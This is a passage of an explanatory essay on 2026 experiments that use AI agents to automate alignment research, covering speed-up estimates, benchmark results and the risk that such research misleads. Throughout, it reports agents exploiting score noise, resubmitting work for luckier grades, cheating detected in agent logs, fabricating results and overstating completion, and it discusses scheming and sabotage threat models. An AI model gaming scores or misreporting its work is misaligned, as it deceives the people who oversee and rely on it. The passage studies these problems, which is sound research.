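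Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using its own training systems. The score improved by 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. Accounts of this test disagree about which method failed. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method, and *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, a news report in The Decoder, also says the winning method's gains disappeared in production. But Wen and colleagues, who ran the experiment, say it was a method that had scored 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 may therefore never have been tested on a commercial model.

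The method uses the strong model's preferences to correct the weak model's answers, but on Anthropic's data those preferences were too weak to help much. The researchers suspect they measured the preferences badly, since they asked the model to choose between two replies without reasoning first. One failed attempt is weak evidence that the agents' ideas cannot work on large models. Tests on small models may also wrongly rule out ideas that would work on more capable ones.

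A search found no independent replication, although the code and data are public. The alignment team at Arcadia Impact has run similar experiments on different problems, with four to six Claude agents working for about 16 hours at a time. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three of them. In the first, scores rose steadily and the supervising researcher thought the run had gone well, but one agent had spent more than ten submissions in a row exploiting random variation in the score. In the third, agents had to gather evidence for an essay that another AI model graded. After about 150 submissions the essay had barely changed, because the agents kept resubmitting it in the hope of getting a higher grade by chance.

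Arcadia considers the second run by far the most successful. The agents reached the maximum score almost immediately, so they designed harder tests and used those to improve their methods. This is some evidence against Wen and colleagues' view that the main task left for people is to design scores that agents can reliably improve. It is a single case, though the agents behaved much the same way when the team repeated the run. The agents' descriptions of their work also became hard to understand as the run went on, so people need more time to check it.

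### What speed-up the numbers support

Nobody knows how long this project would have taken without AI, because no human team kept going until it reached 0.97. The ratio of the researchers' seven days to the agents' five, 1.4, doesn't measure the speedup from AI, because the two periods produced very different results. The agents' five days also came after the researchers' seven, and the agents had the code for the baseline methods from the start.

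If the two researchers would have needed T more days to get from 0.23 to 0.97, the agents made that stage T/5 times as fast. They made the whole project, including the seven days of human work at the start, (7 + T)/12 times as fast.

| Further days researchers would have needed | Speed-up of the agents' stage | Speed-up of the whole project |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 6 | 3.1 |
| 90 | 18 | 8.1 |
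| 365 | 73 | 31 |

There is some reason to think T is large, because researchers had been publishing methods for this problem since 2023, and the two authors reached only 0.23 after a week of tuning four of them. But the agents, unlike the authors, were free to invent new methods, so the experiment doesn't show how fast people would have progressed with the same freedom. Anthropic's August 2026 experiment, on known faults in AI models, used a larger human comparison group.

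The table also leaves out the work people did before and after the agents' five days. Wen and colleagues put substantial effort into making the tests hard to game, and they had to inspect the results. If that work took 60 days with or without AI, the 8.1 in the third row would fall to 2.2. However, they report that understanding and verifying the agents' methods took them far less time than inventing the methods would have. If so, checking was not yet the bottleneck, although they expect agents that pursue only a score to produce ideas that are much harder to verify.

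The authors suggest that thousands of agents working in parallel could compress months of research into hours. Their results point to two obstacles. An experiment that builds on an earlier one can't start until the earlier one finishes, and even these small models took up to two hours to train. Agents also tend to converge on the same ideas, so a thousand copies would do much less than a thousand times as much useful exploration unless someone assigned them different ideas to pursue.

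The speed-up on this project, even if it were known exactly, would not apply to alignment research as a whole. Anthropic deliberately chose a problem that is unusually easy to automate because one number measures success. In the earlier formula, the experiment is evidence about s (how much faster AI makes a certain kind of work) but not about p (the share of alignment research that is of that kind). If p were 30% and AI did that part ten times as fast, the field as a whole would move only about 1.4 times as fast.

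Much of the rest consists of hard-to-supervise tasks, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that people would fail to notice systematic errors in such work. Chen and colleagues caution that even the results of the August experiment may not extend to it. Arcadia's experience also suggests that gains on single tasks do not automatically speed up research as a whole. Its team built its agent system partly to speed up its own research, but *Lessons from building an automated research scaffold* (2026) reports that the system was not valuable for that.

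Anthropic chose weak supervision partly because solving it could raise p. If the agents found a method that worked across many subjects, developers could use it to train agents to do better at research tasks that people can judge only imperfectly, such as planning a project. The agents would then help automate the parts of alignment research that they cannot do well now.

This is a good reason to work on the problem, but it depends on methods transferring much further than they have so far. The server could calculate a PGR only because the researchers already had the correct answers. For work beyond human ability there will be no such answers, so agents will have to develop their methods on problems that people can mark, then apply them where nobody can measure how well they work. Nobody would then notice a drop like the one from 0.94 on mathematics to 0.47 on code.

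## Anthropic's August 2026 experiment: AI agents that correct ten kinds of misbehaviour

Some alignment work consists of finding training that stops a model from misbehaving in a way researchers already recognise. On 28 August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents did this work for ten kinds of misbehaviour and reduced all ten. Anthropic checked the agents' methods more thoroughly than in the April experiment on weak supervision, partly by using held-out tests.

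A3, an agent released in March (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), had already automated part of the job. It starts from a single example of a model's bad behaviour and guesses what kinds of request trigger it. It then writes harmful requests of each kind, along with harmless ones that resemble them, and trains the model on suitable replies to both. On Qwen-2.5-7B, a small public model, A3 cut the rate of sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) from 68% to 42% on a published test, with almost no change in general knowledge. On a Llama model, the failure rate fell by just over two percentage points, because the agent devoted 85% of the training to ordinary examples to stop the model losing other skills.

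A3 could adjust the training data and settings, but it relied on one standard training method. The August agents could choose the method too.

### How the agents worked

The agents trained small public models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, which are far weaker than commercial ones. For each failure, the researchers picked a model with plenty of room to improve and assigned a team of five agents to it, all running Claude Opus 4.8. Before a team started, four other agents gave it a survey of published methods that they had compiled.

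Each agent then repeatedly proposed a method, wrote a short paper describing it, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and submitted the result to a separate program for scoring. The scores went onto a leaderboard and a forum that the whole team could read. Each team continued for up to 48 hours, or until its scores stopped rising.

The researchers did not let agents train the target on text from Claude or any other stronger model, because the target might then have improved by copying Claude's better behaviour rather than through the agent's method. Another copy of Claude read the code for every method before it ran. Agents had to write each paper before they saw the result, so they could not make up a justification afterwards.

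Each team tried to raise its model's scores on three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The agents knew the benchmarks' names and their model's starting scores but never saw the questions. The researchers held back one more benchmark per failure for testing. They also used Petri, an open-source auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and tries to provoke the target into misbehaving in conversations of one, three or five turns. An AI judge rates the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 (safe) to 10.

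A model can become safer but less useful, for instance by refusing most requests. The researchers therefore tested every trained model on college-level knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions, and rejected any method that significantly lowered any of these scores.

### Safety headroom closed

Anthropic reports progress as "safety headroom closed", the share of the distance between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that training makes up:

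headroom closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

Suppose a model answers honestly 60% of the time before training and 90% of the time afterwards. It had 40 percentage points to gain and gained 30, so it closed 75% of its headroom. A model that goes from 90% to 95% closes 50%, and one that gets worse gets a negative score. Headroom closed is a stricter measure than the performance gap recovered in the April experiment, because closing all the headroom requires making no mistakes.

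The researchers combined a team's benchmark results by taking their geometric mean, which is the cube root of their product for three benchmarks, the fourth root for four, and so on. The winning method for sycophancy closed about 68% of the headroom on one benchmark and 33% on another. Its overall score was 26%, which implies roughly 8% on the third; an ordinary average would have been about 36%. If the method had achieved nothing on the third benchmark, the geometric mean would have been zero, but the ordinary average would still have been about 34%. An agent therefore could not win by fixing the easiest version of a failure and ignoring the others.

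### Results on the ten failures

The table shows how much headroom each team's best method closed in Anthropic's main runs. Human researchers proposed ideas for seven of the failures, and the last column shows how long a team took, from its first idea, to beat the best human idea.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Headroom closed | Hours to beat the best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 0.0 |
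| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or in a tool's output | 79% | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% | 14.5 |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% | no human ideas |
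| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert action for a needless advantage | 41% | 3.5 |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% | no human ideas |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% | no human ideas |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 7.4 |

The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on the held-out test. The gains persisted when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In the Petri audits, the trained models behaved better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and conversation length.

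But the size of the improvement depends on the test. On three-turn audits for prompt injection, the average rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1, about 86% of the way to the safest possible rating of 1. For deception it fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, about 28% of the way, even though the same method had closed 82% of the headroom on the benchmarks. A method from the middle of the deception leaderboard did about as well in the audit as the winner. Benchmark scores and audit ratings are on different scales, and the audit is harsh because it rates the worst moment of a conversation. Even so, a model rated 5.7 still deceives people, and the 82% overstates how far the agents had fixed the problem.

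The held-out tests are also limited, because the researchers chose them to measure the same cause of misbehaviour in new settings. The deception tests, for example, cover models that lie under pressure but not models that lie because someone told them to, which is a different fault. For power seeking, the held-out test consisted of unseen games from a benchmark the agents were already using.

A side experiment showed that a good result on one held-out test can be misleading. The researchers gave a team of agents a single prompt injection benchmark to improve instead of several. The team's best method closed 71% of the headroom on that benchmark and 69% on the held-out test. But on two other prompt injection benchmarks, it closed only 2% on one and made the result worse on the other (−12%). In the main experiment, the team had to improve all of these benchmarks except the held-out one, so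 this weakness would have lowered its score. The usefulness of the agents' work thus depended on people having several good benchmarks for the same failure.

### Comparison with human researchers

The researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea to describe a training method in detail, and Anthropic then carried out the method.

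The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea on each of the seven failures that people worked on. On two of these, reward hacking and social bias, every human idea scored zero, so any method that worked at all would have beaten them. On the four failures where at least one human idea passed the capability check and scored above zero, the average was 8.6 hours. The agents took longest on jailbreaks, although the best human idea there had closed only 10% of the headroom.

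An agent cost about $4 an hour in AI usage, and Anthropic paid the human researchers $150 an hour. A team of five agents working for 6.4 hours therefore cost about $128, compared with up to $1,200 for one human idea. The $128 doesn't include the cost of the processors used to train the models or the work of the people who built the experiment.

Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the people never saw their scores and could not revise their ideas. A team of agents could test a method, see where it failed and try again about 150 times. A human researcher with the same opportunity would probably have dropped the ideas that scored zero and improved the others. Anthropic also notes that researchers at leading AI companies might have had more time, resources and motivation to develop strong ideas.

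The agents' results also benefit from luck, because each is the best of about 150 noisy measurements. If 150 equally good methods each raised a model's true score from 50% to 70% on four benchmarks with 200 questions each, all would close 40% of the headroom, but the luckiest would appear to close about 49%. On deception, the agents' best method scored about 20% higher than the best human proposal, or around 14 points. Luck on this scale could explain much of that lead, but not the lead on jailbreaks, where the agents scored 67% against 10%.

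The best human and AI ideas for correcting deception were similar. The target model often answers a plain question truthfully but changes its answer under pressure. Asked for the capital of Australia, it says Canberra, but it may go along with a false answer if the user offers a $200 tip for a pleasing reply or asks it to continue a text that names Sydney. The human researcher and the agents both proposed training the model to keep the answer it gives without pressure. The agents also added pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything it read.

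Agents working on the same failure mostly settled on one published approach and refined it. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique published in 2023. The agents were good at adapting known ideas to a particular model, but the experiment offers less evidence that they can invent a new kind of solution.

Anthropic also ran 30 new teams that each started from a human idea, and they did about as well as 30 teams that chose their own direction. In a separate test on jailbreaks, giving each of the five agents a different human idea did not help either, because within about 20 methods the team's methods were no more varied than those of other teams. In April, by contrast, agents with different starting directions had done much better than agents without them. The results may differ because all the August teams first read a survey of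 existing methods, which may have provided the variety that people had to supply in April.

The result is evidence against the view that AI needs experienced people to choose its research directions, but only for problems like these. Before any agent started, people had decided which ten failures mattered, how to define each one and which benchmarks to measure it with.

### What the capability check missed

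Anthropic's full report shows that scores for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. The winning method for reward hacking also lowered the model's mathematics score by 10 points. Anthropic's summary for general readers, however, says the agents' fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities.

None of these methods failed the capability check, because the check was too coarse. It tested instruction-following with only 200 questions, so each score had a margin of error of about six points. The researchers rejected a method only if the trained model's whole range of plausible scores lay below the untrained model's, which required a drop of more than 11 to 13 points. Any one of the smaller drops could be due to chance, but all ten scores fell, which suggests that the training made the models worse at following instructions.

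The researchers acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse in ability but cannot show that ability is unchanged. A later version of the paper, by Chen and colleagues, describes the methods as "largely preserving" general capability. The problem is fixable, since a test with four times as many questions would detect drops about half as large. But a search through 150 methods can find ones that reduce ability without failing the test. A company using this approach on a commercial model would need to test a much wider range of skills.

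### Correcting all ten failures at once

Training that fixes one failure can make another worse, so a company needs methods that work on many failures at once. Anthropic tested this on two larger public models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Twelve agents worked on each model for a week, and their work was scored by Petri audits of ten kinds of harmful behaviour. The average rating fell from 6.2 to 4.9 on the smaller model and from 6.5 to 4.3 on the larger one.

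The agents rarely had to make one kind of behaviour much worse to improve another. The main trade-off was with helpfulness. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best method Anthropic accepted scored 21.6, roughly equal to closing a fifth of the headroom on every kind of behaviour. Another method scored 48.0, but Anthropic rejected it because the model refused more harmless requests. Of the 73 methods rejected on this model, 69 had the same problem.

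More time did not help much. On the 72-billion-parameter model, the agents found the winning method with 80 hours left, and none of the 112 methods they submitted afterwards beat it. Adding agents or hours to a search like this may help little once the agents have tried the known approaches.

In the test most relevant to plans to automate alignment research, a weaker model trained a stronger one. Leike's 2022 proposal relies on this step, since it has each generation of AI help align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some initial alignment training but not most of what Anthropic gives its commercial models. Sonnet 5 had to reduce all ten failures at once, and it could create training data but not invent new training methods.

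In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best one closed 65% of the safety headroom on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. That solution used about 2,400 training examples, made from simple templates and public datasets. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure.

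That figure exaggerates the agent's advantage, because the normal procedure also has to address many problems outside these ten, such as political bias. Sonnet 5 was also optimizing the same audit score that Anthropic used for the comparison, and 65% was the best of its more than 50 results. The early Opus 4.8 was only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, scoring 158 to Sonnet 5's 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI ability. The result is encouraging for the first step in a chain of models that align their successors, but a long chain would also have to work when the successor is much more capable than the model training it.

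Anthropic did not test whether the improvements last through further reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Companies use a lot of this training to make models better at their work. If it undid the agents' corrections, someone would have to repeat them or find more durable ones.

### Which part of alignment research this speeds up

The agents quickly found training methods to correct failures that people had already defined and could measure. The researchers deliberately chose such failures and set aside tasks that are hard to supervise.

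The agents still needed supervision even though their results could be measured. After each run, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 to look for cheating in the agents' records, including their written reasoning, and found it in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. None of the 39 was the winning method for any failure. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because it tended to show in the agents' reasoning, but says this may not hold for future models. An agent that tried harder to hide its cheating could make even a measurable result untrustworthy.

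Choosing the measurements also took human work. Before accepting a benchmark, the researchers read about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses to check that the marking was correct and the questions provoked the intended behaviour. Each failure had three to five benchmarks and a held-out test, which comes to 2,000 to 3,000 items in total, not counting the benchmarks they rejected. Anthropic had concluded from the April experiment that designing evaluations was becoming the main bottleneck, and the August results support this.

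An example with invented numbers shows how much the bottleneck matters. Suppose a person can develop and test three methods a day. Trying 150 would take 50 working days, or about 70 calendar days. A team of agents could do it in two calendar days, making the search 35 times as fast. But suppose the failure is new, and people also need 30 days to build and check a benchmark for it, with or without AI. The whole project then takes 32 days instead of 100, so it is only about three times as fast.

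Anthropic lists new failures among the limits. Some have no benchmark because they have only just appeared in the most capable models, or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Others may be too rare to observe reliably. AI could help with this too, and Anthropic proposes building tools that turn a few examples of a new failure into a full test. A3 did something similar when it expanded one example into hundreds of requests. But people would still have to decide whether the test measured the behaviour they were worried about, and for a rare failure they might not have even one example to start from.

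Anthropic also expects harder failures to slow the agents down. A 30-minute training run lets a team try many ideas, but some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. If each experiment took two days, a team of five agents would need 60 days to try 150 methods, however quickly it thought of them. Capabilities research usually gets faster feedback, so it could advance faster than alignment research. The agents would then correct most quickly the failures people already understand, while more capable models introduced new ones that take longer to find and fix.

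## AI agents on open-ended research questions: two case studies from July 2026

Anthropic's agents in the August experiment had benchmarks for every failure they worked on. Many research projects begin with only a question, and the researcher has to decide what to measure and what result would answer it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can make those decisions. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results.

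They call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the original researchers without seeing their paper or being able to look up the answer online. Other groups have submitted AI-written papers to conferences for anonymous review. This is a weaker test, partly because review decisions are inconsistent. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers, and the results suggest that a second committee would reject about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the ones that are accepted.

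### The two questions

The first question came from a team that includes researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. A chatbot tends to have a persona, a stable pattern of behaviour that can affect how likely it is to hack rewards or take unauthorised actions. The team wanted to know whether researchers can split personas into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights. For example, they might train a copy of a model to write formally, subtract the original weights from the new ones, and use the difference to make the model more or less formal. The agent had to produce a method, evidence on whether traits combine independently, and a test on a behaviour it had not trained for.

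The second question came from researchers at the University of Toronto and concerns TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Such a model can become less accurate when new data differ from the examples it has seen, and people may not notice because the correct answers arrive late or never. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but not when the data change without reducing accuracy. The alarm also had to use a property of this type of model that older types lack.

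The persona question is alignment research. The TabPFN question is about reliability in general, and its link to alignment is loose.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 to spend on AI usage, separate credits for processors, a virtual computer and full internet access. Each had five days, but both handed in drafts that their own AI reviewer still rated below acceptance, so the researchers gave them a sixth. They stepped in on two other matters, to fix a software bug and to ask for more readable prose. The persona agent spent just over $1,000 of its AI budget and the TabPFN agent about $1,200.

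### Sound engineering, rejected papers

Each agent wrote a complete paper. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem themselves, including four rented machines that kept crashing because of a missing directory. This surprised the researchers' collaborators. Of the 11 who answered a survey before the experiment, 9 expected an agent to get stuck in errors it could not resolve.

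The authors who graded the papers also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas. But they rejected both papers, giving the persona paper a 2 and the TabPFN paper a 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, could not see what problem the new approach solved. The paper's main result was that changing the weights worked no better than an existing method, which adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs. He also found the prose so dense and hedged that it often hid what the agent had done. It bothered him that the agent had picked its five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) without a principled reason, and that its results did not extend to a set of ten. The agent trained the model on text full of words typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly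 by counting such words, so the measure may have been circular. He did find it interesting that a model trained only on the style of misaligned answers did not go on to behave harmfully.

Viet Nguyen objected mainly to the TabPFN paper's logic. The agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. It then recommended an alarm that ignores the model's internals, which Nguyen considered a copy of published methods. The alarm beat two existing detectors on artificial changes to the data, but its accuracy score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 on real changes (0.5 is no better than guessing). The agent did not run the two existing detectors on the real data.

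Nguyen praised the paper's honesty about its limits. Kirgis and colleagues likewise found no significant reward hacking. In five cases a subordinate agent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent, which had been told to double-check, caught all five. These papers failed because of poor judgement, which a search for cheating would not have detected.

### How the judgement failed

According to the logs, both agents gave up on their best ideas early. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and dismissed them all within 14 hours on the basis of small experiments, though it had more than 100 hours left. Each agent started with its most ambitious hypothesis, so rejecting ideas quickly pushed it towards its weakest one. Africa remarked that the persona agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting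 as it discarded each one."

Each agent could send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. In about fifteen rounds, the reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the flaws that Africa and Nguyen later raised, including the hand-picked traits, but listed them among minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started over. The set-up may have contributed to this, since the agents had to deliver a paper and could not just report that they had failed.

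Leike's 2022 plan relied on ideas being easier to evaluate than to generate. The AI reviews offer some support for that premise, because the reviewer recognised that the work was poor. But both papers were poor, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one. One of the outside reviewing tools recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that verdict in their final reports.

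To check whether the problems came from one particular model or its software, the researchers repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent software. This agent used a real dataset, whereas the first had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. It used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. The researchers again found underpowered experiments and no novel contribution.

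### How much two cases can show

Two questions and one repeat run are a small sample. The graders knew an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way, so they may have been harsher than an anonymous reviewer. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they acknowledge this could have affected the design and interpretation.

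The study also has no human comparison. The original authors worked on their questions for months, and nobody knows what a good researcher would have produced in six days. But more time might not have helped the agents, because the reviewers objected mainly to their choices and reasoning, and both Opus agents stopped with most of their AI budget unspent.

OpenAI found that people intervened in over half of its agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. This finding draws on six months of work and many more tasks than the case studies, although the tasks were much shorter. A one-line correction and a complete change of direction both count as interventions, so the figure doesn't measure how much human time the agents needed. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably removed a lot of open-ended work. Very little of what the agents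 wrote was high-level planning, and people still decided which ideas and results to pursue. This resembles the case studies, where the agents could run the experiments but were bad at deciding which ones mattered.

### Later tests

The closest later study, *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), is much larger. Scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-up projects that nobody had published, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. They also set the conditions a good paper would have to meet, which the agents could read. Nine agents wrote 135 papers, none of which met every condition.

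That zero is partly due to strict marking. A single unmet condition failed a paper, and 128 of the 135 lacked some required file or record. But 83 also missed scientific targets, and 114 failed an integrity check, often because the paper did not match its code or claimed work the agent had not done. Opus 4.8 failed the integrity check on all 15 of its papers, which makes the honesty in the two case studies look less typical.

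Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 attempts. In 34 of them, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement and wrote up the shortfall instead of trying to fix it, much as the agents in the case studies had. In 58, the agent checked its own work too leniently. One agent left four planned experiments off its list, used that list to check that it had finished, and reported 41 out of 41 complete.

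Newer models did better. Opus 4.8 met 60% of the scientists' project-specific conditions, Claude Opus 5.5 met 80% and GPT-6 Astra met 84%. Astra also passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers. Its lead may be overstated, because Astra graded all the papers, including its own.

The best evidence that AI is acquiring research judgement comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026). The study separated judgement from programming by having one model choose the experiments and interpret the results while another wrote the code. It gave 24 human experts the same coding assistant and the same 40 hours on a single processor. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight AI research tasks. On the other seven, it used computing time about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts (plausible range roughly 1.2 to 4.3). The best models' efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three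 months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results had improved much more slowly.

These tasks came with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of them, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5 fell from 1.12 times the human level to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison is unfair to the model because the human experts could see their scores. Still, the drop is consistent with the case studies. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much results varied by chance and later ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results.

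None of the 540 AI submissions the researchers classified contained a truly new component, but neither did any of the human submissions, so this doesn't count against the models. The benchmark doesn't test the choice of problem, which the researchers regard as part of good research judgement.

### The speed-up if people keep the judgement

None of these studies measures p, the share of research that AI speeds up, but they suggest that the 80% in the first worked example is too high for open-ended projects. If framing the question and interpreting the results take half of a 24-month project and stay at human speed, while AI does the other half ten times faster, the project takes 12 + 1.2 = 13.2 months. The table compares this with other values of p, including the 12.5% that drafting took up in the example of the law.

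| Share of the work that AI does ten times faster | Time for a 24-month project | Speed-up | Ceiling, however fast the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (first research example) | 6.7 months | 3.6 | 5 |
| 50% (open-ended research) | 13.2 months | 1.8 | 2 |
| 30% | 17.5 months | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 12.5% (the law) | 21.3 months | 1.1 | 1.1 |

At 50%, the research still finishes eight months before the law but misses the 12-month deadline. Faster AI barely helps, because even instant experiments would only shorten the project to exactly 12 months. The asymmetry now changes the outcome only for deadlines between about 13 and 21 months, instead of about 7 to 21. Six months of human checking would extend the research to 19.2 months and remove most of its lead over the law.

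The result depends on how much AI helps people with their half of the work. In the earlier example based on Africa's forecast, AI also sped up formalisation, and the project took 10.2 months and met the deadline. But AI help could also slow people down. An expert needs days to grade a paper like the two in the case studies, so a team that received many of them would spend part of its time finding out that they were useless.

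The 50% is an assumption about AI in 2026, and TasteVal suggests that AI may soon do more of the experiment design, at least where results can be scored. The need for a score may favour capabilities research, which has clearer feedback. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of improving measured scores. If AI could do 80% of capabilities research but only 50% of alignment research ten times faster, capabilities research would speed up by a factor of 3.6 and alignment research by a factor of 1.8.

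## Why automated alignment research could mislead without any sabotage

The researchers who graded the two rejected papers could see that the work was poor. Research that is wrong but looks sound and passes review would be more dangerous. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that such research could persuade people to release a dangerously misaligned AI, even if the agents doing the research have no hidden aims.

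Bowkis and colleagues worry that automated alignment research could fail while appearing to succeed. The plan could also fail in other ways. An agent with hidden aims could sabotage the research deliberately, and people would then need stricter checks than an honest agent requires. People and agents might also find no way to align the next AI, but then they would know that they had failed.

### From research results to a release decision

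Bowkis and colleagues picture automation as a chain like the one Leike proposed in 2022, in which each AI helps people align its successor. Each release depends on an overall safety assessment, which they define as an estimate of the probability that the next AI is not scheming. This assessment could be a formal argument, a company's risk report or one person's judgement.

The risk estimate must be both low and calibrated. If people assess many AI systems as having a 1% chance of scheming, about one in a hundred of those systems should turn out to be scheming. A calibrated estimate of 40% would stop the release of a dangerous system, but if people mistakenly put the risk at 1%, they would release it. A 2% risk at each of five independent steps in the chain also adds up to almost 10%. Because each new AI will help assess its successor, people must also estimate whether they will be able to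 judge the new AI's research.

Some of the work behind such an assessment, such as writing the code for an experiment, is crisp, meaning that experts can agree on whether it is right. Other work is fuzzy, because nobody can state exactly what a good result would be. Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to supervise. People can't define precisely what makes a picture show a bus, but they recognise one when they see it. The problem is with fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise because people's judgement is also unreliable. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, accepted without evidence that a substance called the aether carried light waves.

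An overall safety assessment includes at least two tasks of this difficult kind. The first is deciding whether a measurement captures what matters. Researchers can't safely give a powerful AI the chance to cause a disaster and watch what it does, so they instead test its honesty, look for warning signs in its internal workings, or study weaker models they have trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how well these results predict the AI's behavior after release. The second task is combining many pieces of evidence that depend on one another. In a footnote, the paper adds a third task, deciding which research directions deserve more effort.

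Agents already make small judgements of this sort in work that looks well-defined. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the scenarios and how to interpret the records. People still make the large judgements. In Anthropic's two experiments, for instance, people chose the scores that the agents tried to raise. At a later stage, agents would invent the scores too, and a flaw in one score would affect every study that used it.

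### Five reasons why people might miss the errors

Human researchers make mistakes on these tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect mistakes in AI-produced research to be harder to find.

The most important reason is optimisation pressure. Developers train AI to produce work that people approve of, which removes most of the mistakes people notice but few of the ones they don't. Suppose 100 draft papers each contain one mistake, and reviewers would catch 50 of the mistakes and miss the other 50. If training eliminates 45 of the mistakes they would catch and 5 of the ones they would miss, reviewers will find 5 mistakes instead of 50, which looks like a tenfold improvement. But 45 hidden mistakes remain, so the total has only halved, from 100 to 50.

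AI may also make mistakes that reviewers would not think to look for, because no human colleague would make them. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Once someone notices this mistake, it is easy to fix, and a company could check for it automatically. Other clues would be harder to catch. Models can recognise who wrote a text from very slight clues, so a test written by an AI might give itself away through features that a human reader cannot perceive.

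The third reason is that AI agents resemble one another more than human researchers do. Copies of one model have the same weights, and even different models may have learned from much the same data. If one agent misreads a certain kind of result, the others probably will too. Anthropic's agents converged on the same few ideas in both experiments, which fits this concern, although similar ideas don't necessarily contain similar mistakes.

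The volume of research makes this worse. An assessment might draw on thousands of AI-written papers, with more hidden connections between them than people could trace, and reviewers would be under pressure to read quickly. A company could ask an agent to pick out the few papers that matter most, but it would then depend on the agent's judgement.

Finally, a method for aligning superintelligence might rest on arguments that people cannot follow, because they use unfamiliar concepts or patterns that an AI has found in vast amounts of data. This problem applies mostly to later automated researchers, since early ones would be about as good as human experts, and people can usually follow an expert's argument given enough time.

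The paper cites developers' figures as evidence that the problem has begun. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. These figures show that models sometimes fake success when they can't complete a task, but they don't show that people would be fooled. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch.

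Experiments could measure how often safety researchers miss errors in AI-written work. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposed giving them faulty AI outputs without warning, on the reasoning that people who overlook simple flaws will not find subtle ones. Its author now thinks the design mostly doesn't work as it stands, though something similar might. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a contest in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team uses AI to look for them. Until someone runs such a test, the five reasons are plausible predictions that nobody has quantified.

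### Ten reassuring results

An assessment can be badly wrong even when every study behind it was done correctly. An invented example shows how.

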